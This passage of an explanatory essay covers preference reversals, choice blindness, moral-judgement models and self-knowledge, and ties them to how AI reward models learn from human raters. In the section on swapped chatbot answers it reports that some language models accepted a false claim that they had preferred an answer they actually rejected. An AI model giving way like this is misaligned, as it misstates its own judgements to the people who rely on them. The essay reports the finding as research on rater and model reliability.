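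Reversals also occurred without gambling. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. But when they were asked how much cash today would be as good as each payment, 75% put a higher value on the later one. In another experiment, which tracked what people looked at on a screen, those whose preferences reversed had spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. This fits the evidence that attention can change how much an attribute counts.

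When choosing, people may also favour whichever attribute seems most important, because it gives them an easy reason. In one study, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. A modeller would have inferred very different values of a life from the two groups.

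### Noise and mistakes

Some of these contradictions could occur even if everyone had a stable preference. Suppose 100 people all slightly prefer the long shot, but choose carelessly and set prices carefully. By mistake, 45 might choose the likely bet, while only 15 price it higher. The group will look more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although nobody's preference has changed.

O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, worked out which results this kind of noise could produce. They assumed that a person with a stable preference is more likely than not to favour the same option under both methods, though perhaps much more reliably under one. Even under their strictest assumptions, they could rule out stable preferences in only about 20% of the 323 earlier experiments they collected.

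Most of these experiments supplied only two percentages, one for choices and one for valuations, so they offer limited evidence against constructed preferences. O'Donoghue and colleagues also analysed data in which the same people had both chosen and given valuations, and they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 sets of results. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and more cautious when giving valuations in the other half. The researchers had to assume that tastes and errors follow bell curves, so some of the rejections may be due to that assumption. Still, the better data strengthened the evidence that preferences are unstable and weakened the evidence that they usually shift in one direction.

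The student's answers are hard to explain as noise. If he had one stable preference and made independent errors each time, the chance that he would choose one bet three times and three times bid more for the other would be at most one in eight. But Lichtenstein was interviewing him about his reversal, so his case is little evidence of how common people like him are.

People may instead have a stable preference but make predictable mistakes when they translate it into a price. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) argue that people who find it hard to compare a bet with a list of prices drift towards the middle of the list, which inflates the value of a long shot. In one of their experiments, 151 people chose between bets such as a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 21% chance of $21.25, and mostly preferred the likely ones. Those who valued the bets in dollars put the long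 shots higher. Others named the chance of winning $24 that would be just as good as each bet, and they put the likely bets higher, in line with the choices.

Shubatt and Yang take this as a sign that the same preferences lie behind all three kinds of answer. But Slovic's explanation predicts the same result, because answering with a probability should draw more attention to probabilities. Shubatt and Yang's further evidence is that people reported being less certain about the value of long shots than of likely bets when they answered in dollars, and more certain when they answered in probabilities. If Shubatt and Yang are right, the student had a preference that his bids didn't reflect, but if Slovic is right, he may have had no single preference.

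### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Other researchers have studied what happens after a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick. A researcher held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The researcher then laid both cards face down, slid one across the table for the participant to pick up, and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, the researcher used a hidden second card to swap the photographs, so the participant picked up the one they had rejected.

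The 120 participants each saw 15 pairs of faces, three of them with a swap. They noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting the swaps they mentioned afterwards. Swaps between faces that looked quite different were no easier to spot. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

In some cases, the method shows that an individual's explanation was wrong, which Nisbett and Wilson's comparisons between groups couldn't do. A participant who chose a blonde woman and then said it was because of her dark hair can't have been describing the original choice. But some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. One said the woman had smiled, although the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn.

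*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) looked for differences between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of real ones. The researchers counted pauses, laughter, specific details, expressions of doubt and many other features in 391 explanations from a new group of 80 people. They found very few differences. When the interviewer encouraged people to keep talking, explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and positive adjectives. The study made dozens of comparisons, so these small differences could easily be due to chance.

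People may make up their reasons for real choices too, a possibility the researchers had raised in 2005, but similar explanations don't prove that they do. Someone who really chose a face for its eyes and someone who invents a reason on the spot may both say "nice eyes", because people generally say that about faces.

Swaps can also affect what people prefer later. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that participants often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. Other researchers found that the swapped preferences carried over when people chose between the faces again, and that secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people also confidently rejected a face they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong movement, and that this changed their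 later preferences. People seem to treat what they believe they chose as evidence of what they like. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which reviews research on the effects of choosing more generally, reports that choices change later preferences most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing the kind of rating that AI companies use to train reward models. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed their chosen answer and asked why it was better, but four times for each participant it showed the rejected answer instead. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

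Language models then sorted the explanations by which answer they seemed to describe, and Wu reports that all the classifications were checked by hand.

| What the explanation referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |
| The answer the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer | 21.0% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

Wu also tested how wrong training labels affect a reward model by reversing a random share of the labels in a public set of about 160,000 comparisons. The average gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and when 33% were reversed for a larger one. But the smaller model's accuracy at ranking pairs, the usual check on a reward model, fell by only 4.5 percentage points when 30% of the labels were reversed.

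The logistic choice rule explains most of this difference. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, the recorded share falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. The better answer still scores higher, so the accuracy stays the same.

A smaller gap may therefore do little harm by itself. But Wu found that corrupted models also became worse at picking the best of several chatbot answers, and at 50% corruption they did no better than chance. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs almost destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

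The first of Wu's two experiments doesn't show that labels are wrong, though Wu presents both as parts of one problem. Participants clicked on an answer before the swap, so a company would have recorded the choice they intended. The 91% measures how rarely people notice a false record of their choice. To find out how many labels are unstable, researchers would need to show the same raters the same pairs again, which Wu lists as future work. The swaps would matter more directly if a company asked raters to explain their choices and trained a model on the explanations.

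Replacing the raters with language models wouldn't necessarily help. Wu told 15 models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini, that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always objected. But when Wu removed the model's reasoning from the conversation and left only its choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%.

### What a missed swap shows

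Someone can miss a swap for several reasons, and only some of them mean there was no preference to begin with.

Wu's participants may have forgotten what they chose. They read 40 unfamiliar answers, and the page that asked for an explanation showed only one of them, with no label. A rater can have a real preference when clicking and forget it a few seconds later. More than a third of the explanations described the answer the participant had originally chosen, so some participants may not have read the page. Among undetected swaps where the explanation could be matched to one answer, 62% matched the original. These participants may have been correctly explaining their choice while the page showed an answer they hadn't chosen.

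Participants may also have noticed something odd and kept quiet. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out. It is harder to rule out for Wu's raters, because nine of them never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They could have worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think about it, or noticed earlier and decided that a glitch on a paid task wasn't worth mentioning.

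Wu's participants may instead have had only weak preferences between the answers. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, which suggests that many of the pairs were close. People seem to notice swaps more often when they have stronger views. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people caught 33% to 50% of reversals of their moral attitudes, though those experiments differed in other ways too.

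Choice blindness shows that people can fluently defend an option they rejected, and that how fluently they give a reason doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. It is weaker evidence that they had no preference when they chose.

### When giving reasons changes the preference

Asking people to explain a preference can change it. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams correlated about 0.55 with expert tasters' rankings, compared with about 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

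Wilson and Schooler thought that students who had to give reasons focused on whatever was easiest to put into words, such as how chunky a jam was, and let it count for more than it otherwise would. In the additive model's terms, writing down reasons changed the weights. But disagreeing with experts doesn't mean the students were wrong about what they liked.

A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it used people's own later opinions. Students chose a poster to take home. Those who had first analysed their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over an art print, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. Both experiments were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Writing things down may also help people choose a flat or a pension, even though it doesn't help people tasting jam.

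These results complicate Wu's suggestion that raters should state their criteria before they choose. Doing so could make their choices more consistent, but it could also lead them to give more weight to qualities that are easy to name, such as length or the number of examples, and less to a tone they respond to but can't describe. A company could test this by having some raters give reasons before choosing and others afterwards, then comparing their choices.

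### What stays the same

People are more consistent about some preferences than others. When Shubatt and Yang gave people the same choices between payments at different dates more than once, they contradicted themselves about 5% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 20% on the hardest. Easy comparisons involved little trade-off, such as $60 in 61 days against $40 in 60 days. Broad values may also last longer than particular wants. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which priorities such as security and achievement were relatively persistent, while hunger or a shortage of money changed what people wanted at the time.

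But giving the same answer twice isn't enough to show that someone has a single preference. The student chose the same bet three times and bid 400 points for it three times. Each method of asking gave a stable result, but the two results contradicted each other. A researcher who used only one method would have concluded that the student's preferences were settled.

The components of his preference may well have been settled. He understood the chances and the prizes, and he cared about both whether he was choosing or bidding. But the weight he gave each one seems to have changed between the two tasks. A modeller could fit one set of weights for choices and another for bids, and the result might predict both very well.

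Such a model still wouldn't settle which weights to use when acting on someone's behalf. Slovic stresses that calling the long shot overpriced doesn't make the choice the person's true preference, since the price might be closer to what they would want after thinking it over. For difficult decisions, he and his colleagues recommend helping people build a preference openly, by going through the attributes and trade-offs with them. They compare the researcher to an architect rather than an archaeologist. AI companies already do some of this building when they design a rating task. If they ask raters to pick between two answers, they will learn the weights people use when picking, but they may learn different weights if they ask the same people for marks out of ten.

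## Do moral judgements reduce to components in the same way?

When people decide which of two patients should get a kidney first, they compare the options by their own standards, as they do when choosing a flat or a bet. But they usually think other people ought to agree about the kidney, whereas the flat or bet only has to suit their own tastes. Researchers have studied moral judgements with much the same tools as other preferences.

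### Three principles of harm

People can report some of the components that influence their moral judgements much better than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles. The first is that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act. The second is that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The third is that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

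They wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge in front of a moving boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. Evan does the same by pulling a lever that drops the man from the bridge, so the two stories differ only in physical contact. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also happens to drop a man in its way, so unlike Evan, he doesn't need the man to fall.

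In the study, 332 people rated the stories on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, by 0.1 to 1.7 points, though one difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then showed people pairs they had rated in line with a principle, reminded them which story they had found more permissible, and asked why.

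| Response | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a reason that could explain the ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Was unsure how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

People could usually name the difference between acting and failing to act, but seldom the difference between a means and a side effect. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button. When the principle concerned physical contact, people often identified it and then rejected it. One participant had apparently seen pulling a line as more passive than pushing a man, but added that "that view is hard to justify now". In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied the distinction between means and side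 effects in a large online sample, and also found that people's justifications did not match their judgements.

The 81% figure doesn't show that people used the principle consciously. They had both stories in front of them, so they could have worked out the difference on the spot, as an outsider could. Cushman and colleagues accept this and say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. People's failures to state the principle are therefore more informative than their successes. Most people's ratings of these pairs followed a distinction they couldn't state even with the two stories side by side.

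Cushman and Young (2011) offer a possible reason. They found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect how people represent non-moral events, and seem to influence moral judgement through those representations. If so, people may be able to report that Evan's act seemed worse but not how they came to see it that way.

### Holding on to a verdict without a reason

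The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that this is the normal case. In his account, moral verdicts are quick intuitions, which conscious reasoning mainly justifies afterwards. His best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday, using protection. In an experiment that Haidt and two colleagues described in 2000 but never published, 80% of participants first said this was not OK. The interviewer then rebutted their reasons, for instance by pointing out that the story ruled out a harm they had mentioned. By the end only 32% said it was OK, so most people still condemned the siblings after failing to give a satisfactory reason. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

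According to the online notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, a second study gave some participants a distracting task to do at the same time. They were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts didn't change. That would make sense if people need mental effort to defend a verdict but not to reach it.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that participants may never have accepted the story as told. A person can hear that nobody was harmed and still believe that sex between siblings is likely to damage a family. Participants may also have thought it wrong to break a rule against incest, whatever the consequences. When Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no supporting reason left, they found 14, only three of whom disapproved of what the siblings did.

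In the terms used for flats, the storyteller controlled a cue, the statement that no harm followed, but not the attribute, which was how harmful the act seemed to the reader. A modeller who recorded harm as zero would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that harm played no part in the verdict. Cushman and colleagues also object that someone who condemns the siblings may simply hold that incest is wrong, and can state that principle. That person would know which principle they had followed, even if they could not justify it any further.

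### What a simple model of the Moral Machine missed

Researchers have also tried to model moral verdicts as combinations of features, as others have done with judgements of homes and films. The largest collection of verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people what a self-driving car should do when it must kill one group or another. It gathered roughly 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed the 15 million in which both groups were pedestrians.

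Their starting model assigned a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog, and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty from a side if saving it required the car to swerve, and another if its members were crossing illegally. The logistic choice rule turned the difference between the two totals into a probability. The researchers also trained a neural network, which could combine the same information in any way.

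Next, they looked for dilemmas where the simple model disagreed with the network rather than with the raw data, because even a large dataset contains flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made the equivalent choice. The simple model and the network had both predicted a low figure, so comparing them didn't pick out this dilemma. Binz and colleagues later used the same procedure with Centaur in place of the network.

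The largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one such case, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would let the car kill the human, but only 30% did. In the model, the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Most people apparently saved the human regardless of these factors, so the researchers added a rule that put humans before animals. An additive model has trouble representing priorities like this because enough small penalties can add up to more than any fixed weight.

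The new rule then failed when the human was a criminal, so it needed an exception. In a follow-up experiment, people saved criminals over dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. The researchers also found an interaction involving children. When people chose between a girl and an old woman, adding another woman to each side made them less willing to save the girl's side if that side was crossing illegally. If the values of the people on each side simply added up, the two extra women would cancel out. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking the law, but not an adult who crosses with them. A second experiment confirmed the effect in three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected it.

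| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Values, penalties and the added rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The final model matched the network and stayed readable. The rules improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points because they matter in a minority of dilemmas, but there they could reverse the prediction. Always predicting the majority's choice would have been right 80.4% of the time, a slight overestimate because the researchers used the same data to identify the majority choices and to test them. Most of the remaining errors therefore come from people disagreeing with the majority. The model uses one set of weights for everybody, so it can't show whether any individual follows these rules.

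The penalty for swerving may also combine two components. Someone who lets the car go straight may object to killing by intervening, or may prefer doing nothing. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes the CNI model, Gawronski and colleagues' method for separating the two. Researchers vary the consequences and the moral norms independently, then estimate a person's sensitivity to each and their general preference for inaction. Other researchers have since questioned this method too.

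### Deciding who gets a kidney

Kidney transplants are a more realistic case, because there are fewer kidneys than patients who need them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public, who compared pairs of invented patients and explained each decision as they made it.

Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed the figures. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, reasoning that losing a parent would cause enormous suffering whether there was one child or two. Some counted years on the waiting list only from about the fifth year, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences. Some features mattered only in combination. Two people cared about a patient's children only if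 the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely.

When the choice was hard, some people decided by one prominent feature, while others gave each patient points. Many said that assigning weights best described what they did, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. Their reasons for particular decisions revealed more than their general descriptions. While talking about a feature, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether it mattered.

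### A rule for each feature

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage model designed to learn rules like these from a person's choices.

First, an editing rule converts each feature of a patient into a score. The rule can be a straight line, as in the ordinary additive model, but it can also be a step, a curve that levels off, or flat if the person ignores the feature. In the experiments, each rule could only rise or only fall as the feature increased. The rule for one feature may also depend on the value of another. In the second stage, the model adds up each patient's scores and converts the difference into a probability:

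P(A over B) = σ((h₁(A) + … + hₙ(A)) − (h₁(B) + … + hₙ(B)))

Here h₁ to hₙ are the editing rules, and σ is usually the logistic function. As an invented example, suppose someone assigns 1.0 to having one dependent and 1.1 to having two, and considers the extra years of life only when a patient has no dependents.

| | Patient A | A's score | Patient B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
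| Decades of life gained | 1 | 0 (ignored) | 2 | 0.7 |
| Alcoholic drinks a day | 4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.1 | | 0.7 |

The gap of 0.6 gives B a 65% chance of getting the kidney. If A had a second dependent, B's chance would fall only to 62%. A model with a single weight of 1.0 per dependent would predict 40%.

Cousins and colleagues also show that this structure follows from a few assumptions about choice. The main ones are that swapping the patients' positions doesn't matter, that the comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine the comparison of A with C, and that the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each one. They drop the last assumption for selected features to allow interactions.

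They tested the model on choices from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions. They also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules like those from the interviews. For each person, they fitted the models to 70% of the choices and predicted the rest.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated |
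|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The two-stage model beat the weighted sum by four points on the simulated decision-makers, whose rules it could recover, but by no more than one point on real people. For one participant, the researchers found that whether a patient had any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life counted only for patients without dependents. The model predicted this person's choices with 78% accuracy, against 76% for the weighted sum, and each figure varied by four or five points depending on which choices the researchers held back. The learned rules are plausible because interviewees described similar ones, but they predict choices barely better than the weighted sum does.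 This is Hoffman's problem again, since a weighted sum can imitate a process full of thresholds. Cousins and colleagues say researchers still need to test the models' explanations with users.

The model also cannot represent every rule that people described. One interviewee put years of life first, and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years, and three patients would gain 20, 17 and 14 years and have zero, one and two dependents respectively. The second patient beats the first on dependents, and the third beats the second in the same way. But the first beats the third, because a six-year difference is not close. These preferences are circular, so no method that scores each patient separately can reproduce them, however the model edits the features.

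### The same patients on another day

Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of the 60 pairs in every session, shuffling the order of the features and the positions of the patients. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when one patient had a clear advantage, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion. Only five people never changed their answer to a repeated pair. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves about 24% of the time if asked twice.

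Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these reversals. People took longer when they departed from their usual answer. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they did so and 9.1 when they didn't. They could also take back each choice before confirming it, but did so less than 2% of the time. They reversed themselves most on pairs where their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the logistic choice rule predicts even for someone whose weights never change.

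To see whether the weights changed as well, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Two models of an artificial decision-maker that always followed one rule agreed 89% of the time.

The small gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with strangers understates the real difference. Each single-session model learned from only about 60 choices, while the models of different people used all of their sessions. More data makes a model more reliable, which probably raised the agreement between strangers. The artificial decision-maker was also always consistent on close calls, so the drop from 89% to 80% could reflect noise as well as changing weights.

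Close calls reveal the most about a person's weights, but people answer them the least consistently. Asking the same question several times would help, but the variation may also be something a model should learn. A person who finds two patients equally deserving might pick either one on different days without changing their principles. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that further training on human choices made language models agree with people more and express indecision more often, but that they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate.

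### A change of mind or noise

Averaging repeated answers makes sense if they vary at random, but not if the person has learned something in between. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tried to tell random variation from learning with 404 people who judged pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers split people at the midpoint on two measures, the steadiness of their answers to repeated pairs and the steadiness of the models fitted to each session.

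| Answers | Fitted models | People | What changed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Relied more on their most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, after starting with more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Little; they kept using many features |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The weights on features shifted a lot |

People in the first two groups may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices. Or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest of the table, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Their choices would look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

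The shifting weights in the last group are ambiguous too. Each session had 60 pairs and eight features, or fewer than eight cases per weight, while Dawes recommended at least 15. If someone answers erratically, weights fitted to so few choices will change even if the person's values stay the same. Whatever the cause, these people were harder to predict, and neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the first.

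Giving steady answers didn't guarantee self-insight, either. People who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings differed most from their fitted weights among people with steadier answers, who used few features but reported caring about more. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

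Other people's opinions can also change a moral judgement. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment on everyday dilemmas between people. Participants saw how divided others were and how certain each side was, but not their reasons. Some participants then changed their verdicts or became less confident, while others became more confident. A person might reasonably take widespread disagreement as a sign that they have missed something, or just want to fit in. A renter who learns that most people dislike dark flats has much less reason to reconsider their own preference.

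### Which features may count

In the kidney interviews, people often questioned whether a feature should count at all, which people choosing a flat rarely do about a feature such as light. Almost everyone said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. They disagreed about criminal records, and several hesitated over obesity because it can result from poverty or genes. Some proposed using doubtful features only to break ties. Even people who agreed that a feature mattered could disagree about why. Some counted past drinking because it might predict how well the patient would look after the new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for the damage. Those two groups might otherwise give drinking the same weight but disagree about a patient who had been sober for ten years.

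Self-reports are also harder to interpret because the weight people give a factor can differ from the weight they think they should give it. One interviewee said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, then found that it affected a decision and justified it as a sign of quality of life. Interviewees also tended to mix up how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Keswani and colleagues treat this as a limitation of the interviews, which asked people to imagine helping a hospital write its rules. But connecting decisions to policies may also be part of moral judgement. Someone who thinks a kidney should go to the patient with children is committed to saying the same about similar patients, and a good counterexample gives them a reason to revise the rule.

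A gap between the weights a person states and the weights fitted to their choices can therefore mean that they don't know what influenced them, or that they know and disapprove of it. Some interviewees suspected that they favoured patients with children because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI system would be more objective. A system that learned its weights from their choices would copy this preference instead of correcting it.

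## What is a stated reason worth if it did not cause the judgement?

The kidney interviewees who suspected they favoured fellow parents had found a cause of their judgements that they wouldn't defend as a reason. Conversely, people can sincerely give reasons that had no effect on their judgement, and may still stand by those reasons after learning this.

### Cause, justification and commitment

Someone who gives a reason may be reporting what caused their judgement, justifying it by pointing to something in its favour, or committing themselves to applying the same standard elsewhere. They may also be doing more than one of these at once.

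Suppose a surly agent shows a renter flat A and a charming one shows them flat B. The renter prefers B and says it is because B is lighter, but the agent's charm caused the preference. If B had been as dark as A, the renter would still have preferred it and praised something else. The stated reason is wrong about the cause, but it still justifies the choice, because B is lighter and the renter will be happier in a light flat. It may also work as a commitment, which the renter keeps if they turn down a dark flat the following week, however charming the agent.

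Each use of a stated reason needs its own test. To check the report, a researcher would change the light and see whether the verdict changed. To check the justification, they would look at the windows and ask whether light is good for this renter. To check the commitment, they would wait for a case where light and charm favour different choices. Experiments on whether people know what caused their choices test only the report. A developer who wants to predict raters' next choices needs to know the causes, but one who wants to know what standard raters would accept for a chatbot may learn more from their commitments.

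The cognitive scientists Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier explain why people can be held to the reasons they give, in a commentary published with Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020). By giving a reason, people tell others that they share certain values, decided because of them and will keep following them. If they don't, their reputation suffers. The same pressure encourages people to choose reasons that suit their audience. Altay and Mercier cite an experiment from 2000 in which having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely to. A rater who has to justify each choice may likewise commit to whatever standard they think the company wants.

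### How people know what they prefer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers since Descartes have thought that people know their own minds very differently from how they know the rest of the world. They disagree about what the difference is.

One view is that people detect their own mental states through a brain mechanism that monitors some of them, much as the brain monitors the position of the limbs. When a renter prefers flat B, the mechanism registers the preference and the renter comes to believe they have it. This is plausible for settled preferences, such as a taste for the same coffee every morning. It explains less when people form a preference only because someone asks, since there is no preference to detect until they have compared the options. Even if the mechanism correctly registered the preference for B, it could miss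 that the agent's charm caused it, because detecting a state is different from detecting its causes.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that people can detect their preferences in this way. He argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) that people interpret themselves much as they interpret everyone else. He calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory. On this theory, people are aware of what they see, hear, feel and imagine, including the sentences they say silently to themselves, and they work out what they believe and want from this evidence and their own behaviour. A review of his book on the theory, *The Opacity of Mind* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), adds that in his view people use their ability to read other minds even when learning about their own sensations.

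This theory fits choice blindness well. A participant who is holding a photograph, and believes they chose it, has good evidence that they like the face. The theory can also explain why choosers had an advantage over outsiders in the experiments on homes and films. Choosers could hear themselves think "too much traffic" or feel disappointed at a poor kitchen, and outsiders had no access to those thoughts and feelings. Carruthers can say that the choosers interpreted themselves in the ordinary way but had more evidence. If so, they learned about themselves by a route that outsiders lacked, so the process would partly count as introspection in the sense used here. Researchers could test the idea by having choosers repeat a nonsense word throughout, which would interfere with inner speech. If the choosers' advantage shrank, they had probably been relying on what they said to themselves.

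A third view starts from a remark by the philosopher Gareth Evans. When someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies, alliances and politics, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one, rather than examining your own mind. Philosophers call this view "transparency" because people look through the question about themselves to a question about the world. This sense is unrelated to whether a judgement is transparently reducible, which depends on whether the person can correctly report its components. Carruthers also uses "transparent access" differently, to mean the direct knowledge of one's own thoughts that he thinks people lack.

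*Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out that facts about political turmoil in Eastern Europe don't obviously show anything about what a particular person believes. It is also unclear whether Evans meant his method to apply only to belief. Alex Byrne, in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, argues that it can work for mental states in general, including intentions.

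For preferences, the method would replace "Do I prefer flat B?" with "Is flat B better?" A renter can often answer the first question by answering the second, and most people may do this. But the two answers can differ, since someone may judge that the cheap flat near work is better and still want the one by the sea.

The method is even less suited to finding causes. If "Why do I prefer B?" turns into "What is good about B?", the answer will be a justification. This may be part of what went wrong when Nisbett and Wilson's interviewer asked shoppers to explain their choice of stockings. The shoppers would naturally have looked for good qualities in the stockings and not considered their position on the right, which had influenced the choice.

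Richard Moran, another defender of transparency, is less interested in how people find out about their attitudes than in their responsibility for them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) quotes his claim that people can know their own attitudes without evidence about themselves, and can declare a belief with an authority that no observer has. Gertler (2011) explains in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief* that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one, so the method may not show people what they already believed. This is less of a problem for Moran because, on Gertler's reading, he thinks the authority comes from being in charge of one's beliefs, and brings a responsibility to fit them to the evidence.

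Something similar applies to preferences. If a renter had no view about two flats until someone asked, their answer can't be a report of an earlier preference, but it can still be a commitment they take responsibility for. A developer who asks raters what they think of an answer may therefore get a considered view they have only just formed, which is useful for some purposes but is weak evidence about their earlier choices.

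### Mistakes about current experience

Carruthers's theory assumes that people are at least roughly right about what they are feeling and saying to themselves. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts this, arguing in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) that people often make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they reflect carefully.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is that many people think they see a wide area clearly, with some blur at the edges. To test this, they can stare straight ahead, hold a playing card at arm's length to one side and move it slowly towards the centre. Most are surprised by how near the centre it has to be before they can tell which card it is. In another example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He examines his feelings, finds no anger and sincerely denies it. But he thinks she is usually right,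 because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind.

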